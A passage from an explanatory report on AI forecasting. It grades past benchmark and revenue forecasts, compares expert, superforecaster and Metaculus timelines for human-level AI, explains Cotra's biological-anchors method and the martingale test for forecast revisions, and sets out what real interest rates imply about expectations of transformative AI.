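The groups now look quite different, but the 95 predictions average only about 24 per group. The differences may also have little to do with knowledge, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. Researchers at AI Impacts, which studies AI forecasts, think optimistic predictions are also more likely to be published. In the 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as had published well-known predictions by then. Most respondents did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but the database counts the whole survey as one prediction.

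Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the others. We can infer little about the others from this, because only predictions that AI would arrive fairly soon could have failed by 2012. A prediction made in 1970 for 2040, for example, could not have failed by then.

Their theoretical argument holds up better. Experts tend to do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, but people who predict when human-level AI will arrive get no feedback, though those who forecast test scores get some.

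### A contest over test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Paid forecasters predicted the best score that any AI would have on four tests each June from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results:

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
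|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool AI) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The best MATH score was 6.9 percent when the contest began, and the forecasters expected it to reach about 52 percent by June 2025, but models made nearly four years of that expected progress in less than one year.

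The MATH record came from Google's Minerva model, and Google released the result on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. When progress comes in jumps like this, the closing date can determine whether a forecaster looks far too cautious or slightly too bold.

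Hypermind's software limited how wide a range the forecasters could give, which explains some of the failure. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 40 percent chance that a wider range would have included the MMLU result, but he was 90 percent sure that his MATH forecast would still have missed. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, using software without such limits. They gave only about a 25 percent chance that the score would be above 50.3 percent even by then.

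One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new tests, such as the language test LAMBADA, where the best score had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. The forecasters had only a couple of early MATH results to extrapolate from, so they might have given wider ranges if they had considered these other tests.

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the second year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again, even though they had an extra month of information.

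He also graded his reasoning and found that he had correctly expected larger models to raise the scores, but had forgotten that developers would also train them on more data. Two good forecasts are too few to establish skill, but his reasoning makes luck a less likely explanation.

Another participant declined to forecast the MMLU score because he had known GPT-4's result for months before OpenAI published it. In a stock market, someone with private information can move the price by trading on it, but AI forecasters may not know that an answer already exists inside a company.

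### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a larger exercise that ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with proven records on other questions) made forecasts about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear war, and tried to persuade one another.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, four AI questions stand out because both groups had given low probabilities to what happened.

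| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, scored as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. The experts did better on all four questions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four results depended on language models improving quickly, and anyone who expected that had an advantage on every question.

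Some participants had been warned against forecasting too little progress, and one cited the first year of Steinhardt's contest as a reason "to not underestimate future progress". In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance of a MATH score above 55 percent in 2024, although Minerva had nearly reached that level by the time many of them submitted their forecasts. They raised their estimates in the final round, but the estimates were still too low.

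The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. A general habit of underestimating technology therefore can't explain why they underestimated AI progress.

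Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Similarly, economists have struggled to predict market returns better than the past average does. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. On the MATH benchmark, assuming no change would have been even less accurate than people's forecasts.

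Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with the typical individual, but the medians still did not clearly beat extending a past trend.

The institute has since surveyed a panel of experts regularly. The panel's median forecast for 2026 was a best score of 14 percent on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. A model has already scored 33 percent, but on an earlier set of problems, so the comparison isn't exact.

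### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had several years of surprises to learn from. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares what 421 survey respondents predicted at that point with what happened a year later. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

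| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; an expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
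| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the tests have a second starting score because OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored much higher than earlier models, around the time of the survey. People who answered after the announcement had an easier task, especially on FrontierMath.

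The test forecasts were much better than those of 2021. The largest error was on Cybench, a hacking test. Some people seem to have ignored the existing trend in its scores, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny. A few people hadn't thought carefully about the numbers and predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the maximum scores for its tasks.

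The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, or 0.64 in logarithms. That is more than three times the typical yearly shock to American share prices. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for December was about $6.4 billion. But even someone who started from $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple, at the high end of the growth rates that many forecasters mentioned, would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

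Forecasters also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50 percent each time, but three questions are far too few to judge forecasters by.

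Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey. She writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she was somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. She notes that this is the opposite of the usual view, which is that people underestimate progress on tests and overestimate how useful AI will be.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI automates programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. Eli Lifland said in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that these dates roughly matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when writing began. Lifland's own median for a superhuman programmer was 2030.

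The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that the things it could measure had progressed at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality.

They got 65 percent by averaging the predictions within categories first, because 7 of the 15 were about computing power. A simple average of all 15 would have been 75 percent, and the median was 84 percent.

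The results also varied widely by subject. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench score reached 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete had grown at 66 percent of the pace in the originally published graph. That graph contained an error, and growth was 104 percent of the pace in a corrected version.

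AI Futures Project also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research, mainly because it misjudged how large the speedup already was when it wrote the scenario. At that time, METR had not yet published a trial in which open-source programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. AI Futures Project says its later estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of that year.

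By August 2026 the estimated pace had risen to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of that increase came from the forecasters dropping their old predictions about mid-2025 test scores, including the SWE-bench miss (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026). Their worst remaining error was about public attention to AI, which had hardly increased in the survey they used. The Chinese government had also not merged the country's AI projects, which it does in the scenario.

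Since then, the forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research has started to look more accurate. *AI 2027* predicted a speed-up of 1.9 times by the end of 2026, close to the very uncertain estimate of 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues inferred for Anthropic in October.

Company leaders have missed their predicted dates by wider margins. In July 2020 Elon Musk told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024 he said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the following year, or within two years. Both deadlines passed without such a system. Musk gave no numerical probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for his forecasts, and he had little to lose by moving the date.

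Anthropic told the American government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an AI safety researcher gave this about a 6 percent chance under his own definition. He gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but wanted a more precise one, with smaller predictions that people could check sooner.

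Without such checks, a forecast can seem to be doing well before anyone knows whether it will come true. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates one of the essay's eight main predictions, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong and three as on track, though those three could still fail. The other four were still open or too early to grade.

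### Do the errors share a direction?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI has consistently surprised experts for more than a decade. For example, it cites a survey from mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, in which researchers thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay.

The graded forecasts are more mixed. Of the nine test-score forecasts in Steinhardt's first year and the 2025 survey, seven were too low. If errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, at least seven would be too low about 9 percent of the time. But one strong model can raise several scores, so the errors aren't independent, which makes the evidence weaker. Two of the seven were also almost exactly right. The size of the errors is better evidence of a bias, because the forecasts for MATH, MMLU and Cybench were too low by much more than any forecast was too high.

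*The AI Risk Spectrum* also claims that experts underestimated progress even more than the contest forecasters did. Steinhardt suspected this in 2022, based on informal conversations, but a year later he found that experts who made formal forecasts did better than the superforecasters. He thinks the change was partly due to people taking more care over a number that somebody will check. Experts who volunteer to make forecasts may also be better informed than those who don't.

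The direction of forecasting errors seems to depend on whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Forecasters who extend the recent trend will predict too little progress when it accelerates and too much when it slows. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025, when several of its measures were behind the scenario. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, METR's findings suggested that even the project's August model had predicted progress that was too slow. Correcting for the 2025 errors by making every later forecast slower would have been a mistake.

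In January 2026, Cotra predicted that METR's longest estimate of AI's time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that this forecast already seemed much too low by early March. METR no longer actively updates the series, which stands at 17.4 hours, so her forecast may end up looking too high only because nobody measured the later models.

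She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. That summer, after AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, she thought this forecast had clearly been wrong. But the case was more ambiguous, because she had made a forecast about journal publication rather than mathematical ability.

### From test scores to real work

An analysis for Open Philanthropy of an earlier Metaculus tournament found that forecasters underestimated AI test scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. This fits a common view that AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind. But the analyst was unsure whether some of the measures besides test scores had much to do with AI progress.

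The 2025 results only partly fit that view. Public concern about AI lagged behind the forecasts, but revenue grew much faster than expected. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the *AI 2027* graders wrote that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario and OpenAI's valuation had roughly caught up.

Revenue shows that customers will pay for AI, which is better evidence of usefulness than a test score, but it doesn't measure how much more work they get done. In METR's trial, programmers worked more slowly with AI, while Anthropic's technical staff later reported that it roughly doubled their coding speed. The two groups used different tools at different times, and people can misjudge their own productivity, so neither result establishes how much AI was helping programmers in general.

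The tests also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and few things happening at once, whereas AI companies have millions of lines of code and many projects running at the same time.

### Short questions and long ones

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked researchers about near-term milestones as well as human-level AI. According to the paper, many of the milestones were expected within ten years, so their outcomes would help show which experts were reliable.

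The 2022 tournament gives little support for using short-term accuracy to choose between long-term views. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of various long-term risks. Short-term skill may still help with long-term questions, because nobody knows yet whose long-term estimates are right. Luck could also hide a modest correlation in scores based on 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI.

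The 2025 survey had a similar result. People who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 generally predicted higher test scores than those who expected it later, but neither group was significantly more accurate.

Some people who expect human-level AI at very different times may still predict the same test scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. They disagree mainly about how much the scores mean, so accurate test forecasts can't show which of them is right.

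More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and the experts 9 percent.

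## Open forecasts of human-level AI and superintelligence

Published forecasts of human-level AI range from 2027 to the end of the century. Nobody can check their accuracy yet, but readers can compare how each forecaster defines human-level AI, who was asked, and how the dates have changed since earlier forecasts.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It asks them about "high-level machine intelligence", which *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone has adopted it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. The definition includes physical work, so machines that outperformed every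 scientist but could not repair a roof would not meet it.

| Survey taken | Respondents | 50 percent chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The 2022 survey's figure is uncertain because AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives 2059, while the paper on the next survey implies 2060.

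AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026 and summed them up in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* as "sooner than we thought". The answers were 21 months old by then, so they don't reflect developments in AI in 2025 or 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 percent, before removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals from which AI Impacts took its names. The survey therefore misses many of the people who use new models before their release.

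The dates in the table come from averaging all respondents' probabilities for each year, which hides how much they disagreed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey as the largest of its kind. In that survey, the average probability reached 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047. AI Impacts notes that individual respondents' forecasts were much further apart than those two dates.

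### One question in two wordings

AI Impacts framed the question differently for some respondents, asking when all occupations would be fully automatable. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the average probability reached 10 percent in 2037 and 50 percent in 2116, 69 years after the 50 percent date for machines that outperform people at every task.

The order makes no sense, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, each version of the question went to different people, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But two groups of similar researchers gave answers that cannot both be right.

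The later date for full automation may reflect the order of the questions. Respondents gave dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before giving one for all occupations, and someone who has just thought about surgery may find it harder to believe that machines will soon do everything. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation also requires economic deployment, which would explain a later date too. That explanation is less likely because the question was when occupations would become automatable, which doesn't depend on whether employers automate them. AI Impacts doesn't claim to know the reason.

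The gap between the headline date and the occupation date has narrowed from about 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, when the occupation date was 2098. The 2024 gap is still almost three times the total change in the headline date since 2016. News reports usually quote only the earlier date. AI Impacts called its 2022 headline figure biased because the figure left out the answers about occupations.

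Smaller changes to a survey question also affect the forecast. A survey can ask for the year in which the probability reaches 50 percent, or the probability that the event happens by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing can move the date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. Market surveys have no equivalent problem, since everyone who forecasts next year's return on the S&P 500 is predicting the same number.

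### A panel and a platform

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey defined AGI as a system that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, with no requirement for a robot body. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date is 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

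The experts gave the condition an 80 percent chance of being met, and AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050 if it is. Their overall probability of AGI by 2050 was therefore roughly 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent only some years later.

Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast, has much earlier dates. In late July 2026 its median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. Both questions depend on lists of tests. For the second, a single system must hold a two-hour conversation with experts who cannot tell it from a person, score highly on exam questions and programming problems, and assemble a model car from instructions. Passing these tests is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a good lawyer.

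Metaculus's date is about 18 years earlier than the panel's. The definitions don't easily explain the gap, because each requires something the other leaves out. The institute chose the panelists for their expertise, while Metaculus forecasters choose their own questions, and people who follow AI closely may be more likely to choose this one.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more often than anyone else and has published its reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of its scenario *AI 2027*, moved his median for the start of an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, according to *Introducing AI 2027*. The scenario, published in April 2025, kept 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year.

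The most likely year in these forecasts often differs from the median. A forecaster may give human-level AI a 15 percent chance of arriving in 2027, more than in any other year, and still think it will probably arrive after 2030, because small probabilities for many later years add up. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did. Isshiki, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new central dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence.

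Several newspapers reported this as a large retreat. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of the project's reply, the newspapers had compared the old most likely year with the new median. The model's website had also been using Eli Lifland's assumptions, which gave later dates than Kokotajlo's, and the project changed the default to reduce the confusion.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Lifland's median forecast for automated coding from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's earlier by a similar amount. One reason was new results on METR's tasks. Another was that Kokotajlo now thought automated coding required AI to complete tasks of one work-year, rather than three, with 80 percent reliability. The project's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, puts superintelligence in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments don't act to delay it.

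In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. All of the project's forecasters now expect one in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. thezvi puts the chance of that somewhat below 50 percent. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts rely too heavily on tidy tests. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would imply. METR measured the pace at Anthropic, while Naam's data come from OpenAI, so both could be right about the company they examined.

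| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What must exist | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines that could do every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
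| Metaculus | July 2026 | A system that passes a list of tests, including building a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | July 2034 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

### How long after human-level AI?

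Few surveys include a separate question about superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom (2016) included one in a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They first asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a lower bar than the one AI Impacts uses. The median respondent gave this a 10 percent chance by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. They then asked how soon afterwards machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10 percent chance within two years and 75 percent within 30.

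Those answers depend heavily on who replied. Müller and Bostrom approached four groups, and 170 of 549 people responded. The largest group of respondents was 72 people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Their median probability for superintelligence within 30 years was 90 percent. The median was 50 percent among the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2022, about machines "vastly better" than humans at all professions within 30 years, and the median answer was 60 percent.

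The AI Futures Project expects a much shorter gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. In its December 2025 model, superintelligence arrives about three years after automated coding, which comes before human-level AI as this report's sources usually define it. The gap is shorter because the project assumes that AI will speed up AI research, whereas the survey questions leave respondents to judge that effect themselves.

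Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers that covered AGI and superintelligence separately. About 22 percent thought AGI already existed and another 44 percent expected it within five years, yet more than half of all respondents said it would need a fundamental breakthrough. Only about 6 percent thought superintelligence already existed, while 21 percent expected it in six to ten years and 13 percent thought it might take more than 25. Each percentage point represents about one person, and the six or so who thought superintelligence already existed were probably using a looser definition than the one in the question.

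### A date built from computing power

In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, usually known as "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra tried to calculate when a developer could afford to train transformative AI.

1. Estimate how many calculations the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra used biology for reference points. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ calculations between birth and adulthood. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution performed perhaps 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to figures in between, based on training a neural network of roughly the brain's size.
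2. Reduce the requirement over time as algorithms improve. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two to three years.
3. Estimate how much computing a developer can buy. She assumed that a dollar would buy twice as much every two and a half years, and that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit set by the size of the economy.
4. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the requirement. Because the requirement is a range of possibilities, the result is a probability for each year. It reached 50 percent around 2050.

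The third step has held up well. At the prices Cotra assumed, $1 billion would have bought about 4 × 10²⁶ calculations in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent about $500 million on the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ calculations used to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025.

The second step assumed much too slow a rate of progress. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. If the requirement in 2020 was 10³³ calculations, shortening the halving time from two and a half years to eight months moves the date when a developer could afford the training from about 2040 to about 2031.

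But the first step is the most uncertain, and no later data have settled it. If the requirement is a thousand times smaller, the slower date comes almost eight years earlier and the faster one about four, and Cotra's reference points differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that we can infer very little about the requirement from the brain's computing, because the requirement depends on algorithms that nobody has invented yet. Kurzweil's estimate for simulating a brain had the same weakness, since a computer reached the speed he named without becoming intelligent. Cotra answered this kind of objection by saying that a wide range is better than no estimate. Readers can at least see from the range which assumptions matter.

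In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040. She had partly changed what she was forecasting, because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world.

### Testing the revisions

Almost all these dates moved earlier between 2020 and 2025, but a good forecaster should not expect her own forecast to keep moving in that direction. In a market, expecting a price to keep rising would be a reason to buy today, and Samuelson's rule for prices also applies to her forecasts. The probability she gives to human-level AI by 2040 should be a martingale, which means that the change she expects, averaged over all the news that might arrive, is zero.

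The rule applies to the probability for a fixed year and only loosely to median dates, which can make a change of mind look larger than it is. When Cotra's median moved ten years earlier in 2022, her probability of transformative AI by 2050 rose only from about 50 to 60 percent. The median moved that far because her probabilities were spread thinly over the century.

Metaculus forecasts for both of the site's AI milestones went from about 50 years away to about five, according to Sarma and colleagues. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reviewed the forecasts in early 2025 and gave the later of the two dates as 2031. By July 2026 that date had moved to October 2032. In Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, the risk expert Malcolm Murray says many others also moved their dates later during 2025, as they realised how uneven AI's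 performance was.

Moves like the recent ones on Metaculus can be rational. Suppose AI has the same small chance of arriving at any moment, and the average wait is 20 years. After a year without it, the average wait is still 20 years, so a good forecaster moves the expected date one year later. There is a 78 percent chance that she will do this five years in a row. The rule that a rational forecast has an expected change of zero still holds, because each year there is also a 5 percent chance that AI arrives and the date jumps about 19 years earlier. Metaculus's date has moved about a year later in roughly a year and a half, which is about what the passing of time alone would produce.

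The passage of time alone would not cause the long shift toward earlier dates. Forecasters may have been slow to learn from evidence they already had, which would break the rule, or they may have reacted correctly to a few large surprises. For example, ChatGPT came out between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the forecast date moved more than a decade earlier. If nobody could have foreseen how good language models would be, a large revision was the right response.

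There have been too few revisions to tell these explanations apart. The date forecast in AI Impacts' surveys has moved earlier all three times, but three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time. The first move was only a year or two, and the respondents changed each time. In 2023 AI Impacts expanded its survey from two conferences to six publication venues, so some of that year's shift may be due to who answered.

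Adding other forecasters helps less than it seems to. Sarma and colleagues consider the shift towards earlier dates a stronger signal because several independent methods agree on it. The methods may be independent, but the people using them saw the same new models in the same months. If *n* forecasters' revisions have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

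independent revisions. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2. In November 2026 METR's report alone changed several experts' minds, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes. Their agreement afterwards is mostly evidence that they had all read it.

thezvi suspects that the experts were late. He writes that companies had been describing the acceleration for months, and that many of the November revisions "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously". If he is right, the move was predictable. A slow forecaster tends to make several revisions in the same direction, as she gradually catches up with the evidence. Kokotajlo's dates moved later twice up to the end of 2025 and earlier three times in 2026, so three of the four later revisions went the same way as the one before. A coin would do at least that well 31 percent of the time, and the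 revisions concern slightly different milestones.

Skeptics of short timelines have also treated a single revision as a trend. In 2025, when Kokotajlo moved his forecast to later dates, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took it as settled, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, that AGI would not arrive in 2027 or even during Trump's second term. Marcus may still be right, but Kokotajlo's next three revisions all moved the dates earlier.

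A better test would need many unrelated questions. If a forecaster obeys the rule, a probability that starts at 10 percent has at most a one in five chance of ever reaching 50 percent. Researchers could check whether large swings happen more often than that across the thousands of questions on Metaculus. They could also ask people to predict the result of AI Impacts' next survey before it comes out. If people could reliably predict which way the date would move, the survey would be inefficient in the same sense as a share price that everyone expects to rise.

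No trader can profit by correcting these forecasts, so nothing forces them to be efficient. Someone who thinks Metaculus's date is too late can enter an earlier one, but it counts as one forecast among about 1,900. Survey respondents also gain nothing from being right.

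## What bond and stock prices say about transformative AI

Investors lose money if they are wrong, unlike most people who publish dates for human-level AI. Anyone who lends the American government money for 30 years is betting on what that money will be worth by then, and AI could change its value a great deal. If bond prices reflect what investors know, as efficient-market theory holds, they already contain a forecast of transformative AI, though it is hard to extract.

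### Why expecting AI should raise interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) recommend looking at long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in 20 years, or if they expect to be dead. Fewer people then want to lend, so borrowers have to offer more interest. The prospect of either very fast growth or extinction should therefore raise real rates.

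The simplest version of this argument is the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + *g*/σ

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is people's impatience, including their yearly risk of death, and σ measures how willing they are to move spending from one year to another. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1 percent, the real rate is 2 percent when consumption grows 1 percent a year and 31 percent when it grows 30 percent. A 1 percent yearly risk of extinction adds about one percentage point to the rate.

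Actual rates were far below 31 percent. In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that the American 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in 2021 at a real yield of −2.4 percent. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong, in which case there was perhaps $1 trillion to be made in American government bonds alone. The 30-year real rate was about 2.5 percent in 2025. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

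The figure of 31 percent assumes that everyone is certain, and uncertainty changes it enormously. Suppose growth will jump from 1 to 30 percent in ten years' time. If everyone knew this, the Ramsey rule would put the 30-year rate at about 21 percent. If they gave it a 50 percent chance, the rate would be only 4.3 percent, and at a 20 percent chance it would be 2.7. A dollar is worth very little to people who have become fabulously rich, so nearly all of the bond's value comes from the futures in which growth stays normal. If *p* is the chance that money loses almost all its value to its owner before the bond matures in *T* years, the yearly rate rises by roughly

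−ln(1 − *p*)/*T*

The same formula applies to extinction. A 50 percent chance of extinction within ten years would add 6.9 points to the ten-year rate, which was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. If the model is right, low rates are strong evidence that investors didn't expect a transformation within a decade, but much weaker evidence against a 20 percent chance within 30 years. If AI were the only reason that the 30-year rate rose from 1.6 to 2.5 percent, the rise would correspond to a 24 percent chance within 30 years, but government borrowing and central bank policy affect rates too.

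### Do rates follow growth expectations?

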